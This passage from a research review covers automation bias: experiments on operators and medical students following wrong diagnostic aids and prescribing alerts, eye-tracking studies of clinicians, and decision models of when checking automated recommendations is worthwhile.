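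The number of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between versions of the aid. Six did so with the simplest version, seven with the version that listed the steps, and five with the most automated one. Earlier experiments reviewed by Manzey and colleagues had found that wrong advice did more harm when the aid took over more of the decision. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out that effect here.

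The click logs show that only 7 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped a necessary step. The other 11 had called up all the information they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The paper doesn't report how many of the 24 students who caught the error had also checked completely, but even if all of them had, at least 31% of the students who checked completely (11 of 35) still followed the wrong diagnosis.

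The students who erred and those who caught the error did not differ significantly in how many necessary gauges they opened. They did differ in how long they spent on each gauge. During the correct diagnoses, the two groups had taken about the same time per gauge. At the wrong one, the students who caught it slowed down sharply, and those who missed it continued at their usual pace. (The comparison covers all 18 who erred, including the 7 with incomplete checks.)

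Manzey and colleagues attribute the extra seconds to noticing the contradiction, so the timing doesn't show that the other students would have caught the error if someone had made them look longer.

### Three routes to the same error

A student can open every gauge and still accept a wrong diagnosis, either because she doesn't take in the readings or because she takes them in but trusts the aid more. Manzey and colleagues couldn't tell from the first experiment's logs which had happened. They thought inattention was more likely, since the students were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted the aid, but they acknowledged that the data were not conclusive.

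They tested the idea with 88 engineering students, all of whom used the most automated aid. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) first published the results in *Misuse of automation*, and the 2012 paper reports the same experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. The simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it, and the student then answered questions about what the aid had proposed, which gauges she had opened and how the critical readings related to one another.

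Only 11 of the 88 followed the wrong diagnosis, and they got there by different routes:

- **Incomplete checking.** Six had not called up all the necessary information.
- **Looking without seeing.** Four had opened every necessary gauge but could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was actually much lower. The fourth couldn't recall how two readings related, although he had opened both.
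- **Discounting.** One had opened everything, could report the contradiction and confirmed the diagnosis anyway. He could not give a clear reason.

The Berlin group compares looking without seeing to *inattentional blindness*, in which people miss something they are looking at. On this view, the four students kept up the routine of checking after they stopped paying attention to the results. A supervisor who saw only their click logs would have found no fault in their work.

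The recall test supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The three students who got the nitrogen flow wrong all gave the value that the aid's diagnosis implied. They may have clicked on the meter and hardly read it, misread it because they expected a normal value, or read it correctly and later inferred the value from the diagnosis they had just accepted. Questions asked after the decision can't distinguish between these possibilities.

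Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 (about 5%) failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked, compared with 4 of the 5 who checked everything and still erred. The difference is striking even with so few people, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Students who rejected the diagnosis did so because of a particular reading, and people tend to remember the reason for a decision they have just made.

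### The effect of having seen the aid fail

The 88-person experiment also tested whether people become more careful after seeing the aid make a mistake. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some students then received 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and others received 20. The researchers randomly assigned 22 students to each of the four conditions.

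| Earlier experience of the aid | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| Had not seen it fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, 9 followed the final wrong diagnosis (reported as 20.4%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail (4.5%). Reichenbach and colleagues report the difference as significant (*p* < 0.03), but their test is less reliable with counts this low. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, gives a *p* of about 0.049. One more error in the experienced group would have raised it above the usual threshold of 0.05. An effect in this direction is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

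The researchers had expected complacency to grow with every success, but a longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to significantly more errors. However, 20 correct diagnoses took only about two hours, whereas operators of real equipment may go months without seeing a wrong one. The students also believed that another half-hour block was still to come.

The early failure also changed how people checked. In the two groups with the long session, students who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the gauges needed to check its correct diagnoses, while the others opened 92.0%. The gap lasted for the whole session, although the groups did not differ significantly in the time they took.

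The random assignment shows that the early failure made people check more and, probably, err less, but it doesn't show that the extra checking reduced the errors. The early failure may also have made students read the gauges more attentively, which would prevent looking without seeing but wouldn't change the number of gauges opened. The papers don't report which route the two experienced students who erred had taken, and with so few errors, it would have been hard to draw a conclusion from that anyway.

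Before each block and at the end, students rated how much they trusted the aid. Their trust dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid diagnosed one fault after another correctly, but their checking stayed at its high level throughout the recovery. A manager who used trust ratings to decide whether operators needed more training could therefore be misled.

### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

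An aid can also fail by raising no alarm when there is a fault. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) studied whether people who have experienced missed alarms become more careful in general or only about alarms. It analysed data from 23 students in two groups. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group. The other group trained with an aid that detected every fault, and was only told that it might fail.

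In the main session, the students who had experienced missed alarms checked the gauges more often while the alarm was silent (about 19 clicks a minute, compared with 14 in the other group). When the aid first missed a fault in that session, 18% of them made an omission error, failing to notice the fault before the readings became extremely critical, compared with 80% of the other group. By the second missed fault, the difference had almost disappeared (18% and 22%). The other group seems to have learned from a single missed alarm what the first group had learned in training.

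This experience didn't make people more careful about diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was working perfectly, both groups opened about 60% of the gauges relevant to each diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, with almost equal numbers from each group.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks because the wrong diagnosis came after both missed faults in the main session. By then students in both groups had experienced missed alarms, so there was no group without that experience to compare them with. The checks on the first nine faults are better evidence, because the second group hadn't yet experienced a failure. In both groups, most students accepted the wrong diagnosis even though the aid had already failed twice that day.

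In a companion experiment from 2008, with 24 participants, some trainees saw the aid give false diagnoses instead. They later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had never seen it fail. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. According to Bahner and colleagues, training with false diagnoses did not lead people to look at the gauges more often while the alarm was silent. People apparently learn to distrust the particular function that failed, and Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include a failure of each function. Distrusting only the function that failed may be reasonable, since an aid that misses alarms can still be good at diagnosis.

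### A night without sleep

The Berlin group thought tired operators might check less. They had 32 engineering students work one session by day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis during the day session for half of the students and during the night session for the other half.

Seven of the 16 students followed it by day, but only one did so at night. The tired students also checked more, completing 97% of the necessary steps at night compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer over each diagnosis. The researchers suggest that the students knew they were impaired and took more care to compensate, or that checking helped them stay awake. But they also reported more effort at night and reacted more slowly in one of the side tasks.

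Among the participants who received the wrong diagnosis during the day, all nine who caught it had checked it completely. The seven who followed it had opened an average of 61.5% of the necessary gauges, and they had already checked less than the others while the aid was right. Incomplete checking therefore seems to account for most of the errors in this experiment, whereas most of the students who erred in the 56-person experiment had checked everything. But as in Graz, the participants chose how much to check, so the link may not be causal.

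### How far the results carry

The share of errors that follow a complete check varies a great deal between the experiments.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | After an incomplete check | After a complete check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | about 80% | about 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, 56 students | 18 of 42 with an aid | 7 | 11 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, 88 students | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

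Differences in how thoroughly people checked may explain some of this. The students in the experiment with missed alarms skipped a large part of the relevant evidence even when the aid was right, so they had many chances to accept a wrong diagnosis after an incomplete check. The students in the other two experiments opened more than nine-tenths of the necessary gauges. When nearly everyone checks completely, most of the remaining errors must come from people who looked at everything. An organisation that persuades its staff to open all the evidence should therefore expect fewer errors, but a larger share of them will follow complete checks and so be impossible to detect from a click log.

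The evidence for looking without seeing, as identified by the recall test, comes from only four people, and the evidence for discounting comes from only one. The 11 students who made complete checks in the 56-person experiment strengthen the case that such checks can fail, but nobody tested what those students remembered. All these experiments come from the same laboratory and use versions of the same simulation. Neither the Berlin group nor anyone else appears to have published a larger repeat of the recall test.

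The broader finding that wrong advice does harm has more support. In a separate experiment with a process-control simulation, participants worked with an aid that was right several times. It then disappeared for some participants and gave others a wrong answer. Accuracy fell in both groups, but by much more in the group that received the wrong answer.

The participants in Berlin were students with a few hours of training and nothing at stake beyond the experiment. Professionals know their equipment better, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The Berlin results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because every student had been warned to check, and two of the 44 who had seen the aid fail still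 followed it the next time.

Pilots provide the closest professional parallel. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots used a decision aid to deal with ice on the aircraft. Pilots with the aid made more correct decisions than those without it when its advice was right, but did worse when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that the advice didn't fit. In a later simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), pilots looked at the display showing their flight management system's mode and still made errors about the mode.

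## Medical students prescribing with drug-safety alerts

The spacecraft operators always had a diagnosis on the screen to check, but doctors who prescribe with alert software often don't. When no alert appears, the system may have found nothing wrong or may have missed a dangerous drug, and the screen looks the same either way. David Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney tested medical students with false alerts and missing alerts, and recorded whether the students opened a drug reference before deciding.

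### The prescribing system

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, recruited 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities. Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients, each with a short history and a list of drugs, exactly one of which was unsafe. The students had to prescribe every drug on the list except any they believed to be an error. A pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal for one patient, serious for five and significant for three.

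Alerts appeared when students entered orders. They could then remove the drug or override the alert by giving a reason. They could also open the drug's entry in the *Australian Medicines Handbook*, a standard reference, from either the alert or the prescribing screens.

The alerts worked in one of three ways:

- **Correct alerts.** The system flagged the dangerous drug and nothing else.
- **Wrong alerts.** The system missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead. A student could make an omission error by prescribing the dangerous drug and a commission error by leaving out the safe one.
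- **No alerts.** Students knew that the system was off, and the researchers advised them to use the reference.

The researchers also varied the difficulty. Some patients needed three drugs, some needed eight, and some needed three but came with a dose calculation that interrupted students while they were reading drug information. Each student treated one patient in each of the nine combinations, and the researchers randomly matched patients to combinations. They told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against the reference.

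### Errors with correct, wrong and absent alerts

Each figure in the table is the percentage of students in that condition who made the error.

| Patient | Prescribed the dangerous drug: no alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Left out the safe drug: no alerts | False alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three drugs | 45.8 | 7.5 | 79.2 | 3.3 | 69.2 |
| Three drugs, interrupted | 54.8 | 8.2 | 79.3 | 6.0 | 59.5 |
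| Eight drugs | 48.3 | 9.2 | 75.0 | 12.5 | 64.2 |
| All | 49.1 | 8.3 | 77.8 | 7.4 | 64.3 |

The abstract's figures for commission errors, 65.8%, 53.5% and 51.7%, are percentage-point increases over the no-alert condition, not the shares of students who accepted a false alert. With three drugs, for example, 83 of the 120 students left out the safe drug when the system flagged it, compared with 4 when there were no alerts. The difference is 79 students, or 65.8% of 120.

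Even the 64.3% in the bottom row slightly overstates how many students accepted a false alert. A later analysis of the uninterrupted patients includes only cases in which the alert appeared, and it has 13 fewer commission errors. In those 13 cases, the student apparently never saw the alert because they never ordered the safe drug.

Neither the interruption nor the longer list significantly affected the errors students made with wrong alerts. The interrupted group is harder to compare with the others, because the researchers excluded students who never triggered the interruption. That left 84 students with no alerts, 98 with correct alerts and 116 with wrong ones.

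Without alerts, students missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs, so correct alerts helped them a great deal. Some students still overrode correct alerts, which is under-reliance. They often said that the patient needed treatment for the condition or already took the drug regularly.

Counting both kinds of error, students made about 14 errors per 100 patients with correct alerts, 57 with no alerts and 142 with wrong alerts. At those rates, students would make fewer errors with a system than without it only if it were right for more than about two-thirds of patients. This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally harmful and assumes that students would trust an unreliable system as much as they trusted this one. It also assumes that when the system is wrong, it fails in both ways at once, as it did in the experiment.

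### What students looked up

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used the logs of the same experiment to see who had checked. They included all 120 students but left out the cases in which students were interrupted, because the interruption came in the middle of checking. That left six patients per student, or 720 cases.

The simplest measure of search was whether a student opened the reference entry for the dangerous drug, in the case of omission errors, or for the safe drug that the system had flagged, in the case of commission errors. A pharmacist and one of the researchers had made sure the entries contained enough information to identify the errors.

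| Drug and alert | Opened its entry | Erred after opening it | Erred without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug, no alerts | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous drug, correct alert | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Dangerous drug, alert missing | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe drug, false alert | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

When the system missed the dangerous drug, students mostly didn't look it up. They opened the drug's entry about a third as often as they did without alerts. When the system correctly flagged the drug, they opened the entry about as often as they did without alerts.

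Some of the drop may come from the instructions. All the students had been told to double-check, but in the no-alert condition the researchers also said that the system was off and advised students to use the reference to deal with errors. That reminder, which the other students did not get, may have raised the 47.1%.

### False alerts and missing alerts

A false alert names a drug and links to its entry, so the student can check it with one click. When an alert is missing, nothing singles out the dangerous drug, so the student has to look up every drug on a list of three or eight to be sure of finding it. This probably explains why students opened the relevant entry in 48.9% of cases with a false alert but in only 15.4% of cases with a missing one.

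By coincidence, the error rates in the last two rows are the same to one decimal place. Whether the alert was false or missing, students erred in 45.9% of cases when they had opened the relevant entry and in 82.8% when they had not. The overall error rates differ (64.8% for false alerts, 77.1% for missing ones), but arithmetically the whole gap comes from how often students opened the entry. If *a* is the share of cases in which they opened it, the error rate is 82.8 − 36.9*a* for both false and missing alerts.

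When the system was off, students missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs, so many who prescribed an unflagged one would have done so anyway. Hardly anyone left out the safe drug without an alert. False alerts therefore raised the rate of commission errors (leaving out the safe drug) by about 57 percentage points, while missing alerts raised the rate of omission errors (prescribing the dangerous drug) by only about 29. False alerts changed more decisions even though students were more likely to check them.

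Every missing alert came with a false one for the same patient, which Lyell and colleagues acknowledge limits what they can conclude about either failure. The false alert may have distracted students from the dangerous drug. Each patient had exactly one such drug, and a student who had noticed this pattern might have stopped looking once the system flagged something. A condition with a missing alert and no false one would show how much harm a missing alert does by itself.

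They advise clinicians to check whenever they suspect a problem, even without an alert, because checking every prescription is impractical. But this helps only if something makes clinicians suspicious, and students who relied on the system had less reason to be. The advice to check unfamiliar drugs is easier to follow, because prescribers usually know which drugs they seldom use.

### How much of the harm came from checking less

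Fewer look-ups explain only part of the rise in omission errors. In the uninterrupted cases, students prescribed the dangerous drug 47.1% of the time without alerts and 77.1% of the time with wrong alerts. If they had opened the drug's entry as rarely as they did with wrong alerts, but kept the no-alert error rates in the table, the total would have been about 54%. By this calculation, fewer look-ups account for about 7 of the 30 extra percentage points, or about 12 if the error rates for wrong alerts are used instead. Both estimates assume that opening the entry itself lowered the error rate.

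Most of the rise therefore has another cause. Students who never opened the entry still caught the dangerous drug in 42.5% of cases without alerts, presumably from memory or from another drug's entry. With wrong alerts, they caught it in only 17.2%. They may have thought less about the drugs on the list because they expected the system to find any danger, or the false alert may have distracted them. In a separate analysis of the same experiment, students who made omission errors reported less mental effort than those who didn't, but there was no such difference for commission errors.

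Nearly half of the students who opened the right entry when the alert was wrong still erred, much like the Berlin operators who looked without seeing. But a drug entry contains a page or more of text, while a gauge displays a single number. A student could open the entry, read about the dose and close it before reaching the relevant warning, and the logs would not show this.

### Time spent in the reference

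Lyell and colleagues measured how much students read by calculating a *view-time percentage*, the time spent viewing drug references divided by the total time on the task. A student who takes 165 seconds over a patient and has a reference open for 33 of them has a view-time percentage of 20%. They used a percentage because eight prescriptions take longer to enter than three.

They calculated it only for the 466 cases in which a student opened at least one reference, and excluding missing records and outliers left 366. The figures below are averages from a statistical model that accounts for some students habitually reading more than others.

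| Comparison | View-time percentage |
|---|---|
| No alerts | 34.0 |
| Correct alerts | 18.2 |
| Wrong alerts | 26.6 |
| Made an omission error / did not | 24.7 / 28.4 |
| Made a commission error with wrong alerts / did not | 23.6 / 29.7 |

Students spent a smaller share of their time reading when they had alerts, and those who made errors read less than those who didn't. The differences linked to errors, 3.7 and 6.1 percentage points, are small. They amount to about six and ten seconds of the median 2 minutes 45 seconds spent on a three-drug patient.

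The measure counts time spent on every drug, so a student who studied two harmless drugs and ignored the dangerous one could still score highly. Reading and resolving an alert also adds to the total time, which lowers the percentage even if the student reads just as much. But the measure leaves out students who opened nothing, which is the most extreme way of checking less.

Students also had a lower view-time percentage for eight-drug patients than for three-drug patients (19.5% vs. 33.6%). Multiplying these percentages by the median task times gives about 63 seconds of reading for eight-drug patients and 55 for three-drug patients. Students seem to have spread about the same reading time over more drugs, but their error rates with wrong alerts were no higher for eight-drug patients.

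### Whether more checking would have prevented the errors

Every student worked with correct, wrong and absent alerts, and the researchers randomised how these were paired with patients. This is strong evidence that wrong alerts caused errors and changed what students looked up. Lyell and colleagues also consider it "very likely" that checking less caused errors. But the students, like those in Graz and Berlin, chose how much to check: 34 opened at least one reference for every patient, and 11 never opened any. Greater ability or an existing suspicion about a drug could therefore explain some of the link between checking less and making errors.

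Students' prior knowledge could also hide some of the benefit of checking. A student who is sure that a drug is dangerous can avoid prescribing it without checking, so the group that didn't check includes some who didn't need to.

The results with correct alerts offer some support for a causal link. If the students who opened the entry made fewer errors simply because they were more careful, they should also have done better when the alert was correct. Their error rate was only slightly lower (7.5% compared with 9.0%), which is consistent with the entry helping mainly by supplying information that the alert doesn't. But students made only 20 errors with correct alerts, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

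The size of the problem in hospitals is even less certain. The students had little prescribing experience, their mistakes could not harm real patients, and the system, when switched on, was wrong for half of the patients. Working doctors frequently override alerts, as Lyell and colleagues note, so they may accept fewer false ones. But unlike the students, they work under time pressure, and may have less time to look up a drug that the system hasn't flagged.

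### Later studies of pharmacists and doctors

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 30 American pharmacists. Each pharmacist compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images 200 times, with AI advice half the time. The evidence was always on the screen, so they never had to decide whether to open it.

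In this task, pharmacists looked at the filled bottle for longer when the advice was wrong (a median of 1.30 seconds) than when it was right (0.81 seconds). They may have noticed that the advice didn't fit the picture and looked again. But the wrong advice consisted of real mistakes by the AI, which the researchers deliberately over-represented, and pills that the AI misidentifies may also be harder for people to identify.

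The researchers randomly assigned half of the pharmacists to see how uncertain the AI's verdict was, as well as the verdict itself. These pharmacists looked at the filled bottle for longer (a median of 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80 for the other group). *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the pharmacists' decisions. According to Tsai and colleagues' summary, the uncertainty display protected pharmacists against wrong advice to approve a misfilled bottle, while wrong advice lowered accuracy in the group without it. The longer looks may not be the reason for this protection, because the display also warned pharmacists when the AI's verdict was uncertain.

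A smaller experiment with intensive-care doctors found no clear link between their gaze and how much AI advice influenced them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 doctors chose doses of two treatments for a simulated patient, saw AI advice and then chose again. The researchers measured the advice's influence as the change in dose divided by the difference between the first dose and the advised dose. For example, a doctor who starts at 100 millilitres an hour, sees advice of 300 and moves to 200 scores 0.5.

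Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations) than when it was safe (704). Almost all the extra looks went to the recommendation rather than the explanations beside it. The number of looks did not clearly predict how far doctors followed the advice, although 19 people are too few to rule out a link.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) required 46 doctors to judge the sources cited for each AI answer, so checking was not optional. In the Sydney experiment, the reference always contradicted a wrong alert, but here a source could seem to support a wrong answer. Doctors who had been right at first switched to the wrong answer in 15 of 23 cases when the sources seemed to support it, and in 2 of 25 when they found no support.

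## When checking is worth its cost

Prescribers who looked up every drug would catch many dangerous orders, but they don't have the time, and after some look-ups they would wrongly drop a safe drug. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the recommendations are wrong, how well the reviewer can tell when they are, and how serious a mistake would be.

### The gain from a single check

Let *p* now be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches and corrects the error, and *f* the chance that a check leads the reviewer to overturn a right answer. A wrong decision causes a loss *L*, and the check costs *c* in the same units. Compared with accepting the recommendation unread, checking gains her

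*p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·L* − *c*.

The first term is the loss she prevents and the second is the loss she causes. Suppose *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05, *L* = 100 and *c* = 3. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, on average she prevents a loss of 8, causes a loss of 4.5 and spends 3 on checking, for a gain of 0.5. If one in twenty is wrong, she prevents 4, causes 4.75 and spends 3, so she is 3.75 worse off. Her accuracy then falls from 95% to 94.25%, so checking would be a mistake even if it took no time.

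With these numbers, a check is worth its cost once *p* exceeds (*fL* + *c*) / ((*d* + *f*)*L*), or 9.4%. Between 5.9% and 9.4%, checking makes decisions more accurate, but not by enough to justify its cost. Below 5.9%, it makes them less accurate. Higher stakes don't change that lower limit, because *L* multiplies the errors she causes as well as those she prevents. A more careful check would lower it. If she overturned only 1% of right answers, checking would be just about worth its cost at *p* = 0.05.

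The formula gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but one is often more harmful than the other. If only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, the same check is still worthwhile when accepting a wrong recommendation does about ten times as much harm as overturning a right one. The difference could easily be that large when the wrong recommendation is to prescribe a lethal drug.

### What to open first and when to stop

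A check usually involves looking at several pieces of information, some more useful than others. Suppose the recruiter can open an applicant's qualifications, work history and interview transcript, and that any error in the recommendation shows up in only one of them. The table divides the check above into these three parts.

| What she opens | Errors it reveals | Right answers she overturns | Cost | Gain at *p* = 0.10 | Gain at *p* = 0.05 |
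|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | 50% | 1% | 0.5 | +3.6 | +1.05 |
| Work history | 25% | 1% | 1 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| Transcript | 5% | 3% | 1.5 | −3.7 | −4.1 |
| All three | 80% | 5% | 3 | +0.5 | −3.75 |

At *p* = 0.10 she should open the first two and stop, which gains her 4.2 instead of 0.5. At *p* = 0.05 she should read only the qualifications. So a partial check may be worthwhile even when a full one isn't.

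If she can stop as soon as she finds an error, she should start with whatever reveals the most errors for the effort it takes. The best order therefore depends on where the errors are likely to be, which is not always at the top of a ranking. Each time she checks and finds nothing, the recommendation becomes more credible. If she reads the qualifications and finds no problem, the chance that the recommendation is wrong drops from 10% to about 5%, which makes the next check less valuable.

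People tend to stop once they have something that works. Müller and Pohl (2024), in *Information acquisition in Adapt/Exchange decisions*, gave participants a simulated engineering task in which they could adapt a machine component already in use or exchange it for a new one. They could test either component against a list of requirements. Participants tested the new component least often when the current one easily met the requirements. They still tested it sometimes in this case because a few people went straight to the new component instead of testing the current one first.

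People also don't always start with the most useful evidence. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Do Reductions in Search Costs for Partial Information … Lead to Better Consumer Decisions?*, studied a feature that the review site Yelp introduced in August 2015, which used AI to sort restaurant photographs into categories. They compared the same restaurants on Yelp and TripAdvisor before and after the change, and found that Yelp users made worse choices afterwards. Judging by the complaints, users had become less aware of poor service, which reviewers wrote about but photographs don't show.

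Making one kind of evidence easier to find can't hurt someone who searches optimally, because she can always search as she did before. The Yelp users, however, apparently looked at whatever had become easier to find. The result assumes that the two sites would otherwise have changed in parallel, and choosing a restaurant differs from reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. Still, it is a reason to worry about dashboards that summarise some of the evidence and require a click to see the rest.

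### Optimal sampling

If the best policy is sometimes to look very little, a missed error doesn't prove that the reviewer was complacent. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument about operators who monitor automated equipment. In their view, researchers must first work out how often an ideal operator would look at each instrument. An operator is complacent only if she looks less often than that, and if she looks more often, she is too suspicious and neglects her other work.

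Even an operator who checks as often as she should will miss some warnings. Suppose a warning light stays on for 10 seconds, and her other duties make it best to glance at it every 20 seconds. If the light is equally likely to come on at any moment, she will miss half of the warnings. An experimenter who counted only the misses would wrongly conclude that she was complacent.

The ideal is hard to work out. Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, worked it out for a flight simulation in which people handled several tasks and automation handled one. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and concluded that the best way was the same however reliable the automation was. In the formula above, reliability stops mattering only if looking takes almost no time or effort and never leads anyone to overturn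 a right answer, because then even a tiny chance of error justifies a look. A later modelling paper, *Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018), concluded the opposite, that people should adapt their strategy to the reliability of their information.

Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their model to data from earlier experiments. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it inefficiently, as the complacency account predicts. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. By this standard, the operators in the spacecraft simulation, who opened nearly every necessary gauge, were probably close to ideal, since opening each gauge took only a click.

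### Rational inattention

The economic theory of *rational inattention* is a more general account of when to stop looking. It assumes that a person chooses how much to find out by weighing the benefit of being right against the effort of thinking. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) use it in *Human and Machine* to work out how a machine's input should change a person's effort and errors.

In their basic model, the person has to answer yes or no, and gains 1 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. She starts with a belief *µ*, the probability that "yes" is correct. Thinking reduces her uncertainty, measured as entropy, and each unit of reduction lowers her payoff by *λ*. A high *λ* can represent time pressure or distraction. The machine examines part of the evidence without error, and using it takes her no effort. Sometimes it finds a fact that proves the answer is "no". Otherwise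 her belief in "yes" rises to *µ*⁺, and she decides whether to think further.

Boyacı and colleagues prove that she thinks only if her belief lies between 1/(*e*^(1/*λ*) + 1) and *e*^(1/*λ*)/(*e*^(1/*λ*) + 1). When she does think, her accuracy equals the upper limit. If *λ* is about 0.72, the limits are 20% and 80%, so she answers without thinking if she is already at least 80% sure either way, and otherwise thinks just enough to be right 80% of the time.

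Their formulas give the following results for a recruiter with this *λ* who considers 100 applicants. In the first pair of rows, 15 applicants are suitable and the program rules out 70. In the second pair, 50 are suitable and it rules out 39.

| Suitable applicants | Help | What she does | Unsuitable accepted | Suitable rejected | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | Rejects everyone unread | 0 | 15 | 85 |
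| 15 | Program | Studies the remaining 30 | 3 | 3 | 94 |
| 50 | None | Studies everyone | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 50 | Program | Accepts the remaining 61 unread | 11 | 0 | 89 |

In the first case, the program gives her more work, which might surprise an employer who bought it to save recruiters' time. Suitable applicants were too rare for reading to be worthwhile, but half of those who remain are suitable, so reading is now worthwhile. In the second case, she stops reading and accepts 61 people based only on the program's recommendation. An observer would probably call this automation bias, but she makes fewer mistakes than when she studied everyone.

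The reviewer also accepts more unsuitable applicants with the program than without it in both cases. In the model, this kind of error can increase, but suitable applicants never fare worse and overall accuracy never falls. Boyacı and colleagues extend the accuracy result to a machine that makes mistakes. The result still holds because the reviewer knows exactly how reliable the machine is and allows for it. She also bears the full loss when she is wrong. Real reviewers often lack that knowledge, and many bear only a small part of the loss.

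### Misjudged error rates and other people's losses

Overall, the medical students in Sydney made about 78 errors per 100 patients with the alert system on, compared with 57 with it off. A rational reviewer who knew how often the system was wrong would have done at least as well with the alerts as without them.

People learn *p* slowly from experience. In the first spacecraft experiment, the aid was right 18 times before it gave a wrong diagnosis. An aid that is wrong 15% of the time would still be right 18 times in a row about once in 20 attempts, so the students couldn't be sure that *p* was below 9.4%, the level at which the check in the example becomes worthwhile. A reviewer who accepts everything unread may never learn *p*. The formula therefore understates the value of her early checks, which also help her decide whether to keep checking.

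People can judge an algorithm's reliability well when they get constant feedback. Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, had over 400 people play an online game in which they drilled for oil on a map while a program suggested where to drill. Players followed the suggestions more closely when the program was more accurate, and the researchers describe the players' behaviour as mostly rational. But the players saw how much oil they had found after every click, whereas a recruiter seldom learns how the applicants she rejected would have performed.

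Misjudgement can also lead people to search too much. Müller and Pohl describe experiments by Fiedler and colleagues (2021) in which people could sample the past performance of two stocks before choosing between them. Each extra sample improved the choice a little but left less time for further choices, and people took so many samples that they earned much less than they could have.

A reviewer who knows *p* exactly may still check too little if other people bear the loss. Suppose the recruiter bears only a tenth of the loss from a bad hire, so that *L* is 10 for her and 100 for her employer. The check in the example is then worthwhile for her only if more than 41% of recommendations are wrong. At an error rate of 30%, her employer would gain 17.5 from each check, while she would lose about 1. Skipping the check is rational for her, so telling her the true error rate would not change her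 decision.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua (2022) argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a reviewer who saves effort in this way may relax so much as the AI improves that her decisions get worse. In his model, checking takes a fixed amount of effort, *C*, and always reveals the right answer. She checks only when her chance of error from relying on the AI is greater than *C*. She is always right when the AI is useless, because she checks everything, and when it is perfect, even though she checks nothing. Between these extremes, she sometimes trusts the AI when it is wrong.

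Whether switching to a more accurate AI lowers the reviewer's own accuracy depends on *C*. Suppose half the candidates are suitable, a correct decision is worth 1, and *C* is 0.1. By the model's formulas, the reviewer accepts the AI's verdict in 20% of cases if the AI is right 75% of the time, and in 51% of cases if it is right 85% of the time. Her accuracy falls from 99% with the first AI to 98.4% with the second. If *C* is 0.3, her accuracy rises from 91% to 93%. Even when her accuracy falls, the effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses, so the better AI is a problem only for an employer who cares about accuracy and not about her effort.

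Boyacı and colleagues start from a similar premise but find that accuracy can't fall. In their model, the reviewer accepts a case unread only when she is already at least as sure as thinking would have made her. In Dell'Acqua's model, thinking gives certainty, so every case she leaves unread adds some risk. Knowing that reviewers save effort rationally is therefore not enough to tell whether better AI makes decisions worse.

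Dell'Acqua tested his prediction on 181 freelance recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software job. They had to decide whom to interview, judging applicants only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adults that had tested each person's mathematical skills, so there was a correct answer for every applicant. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

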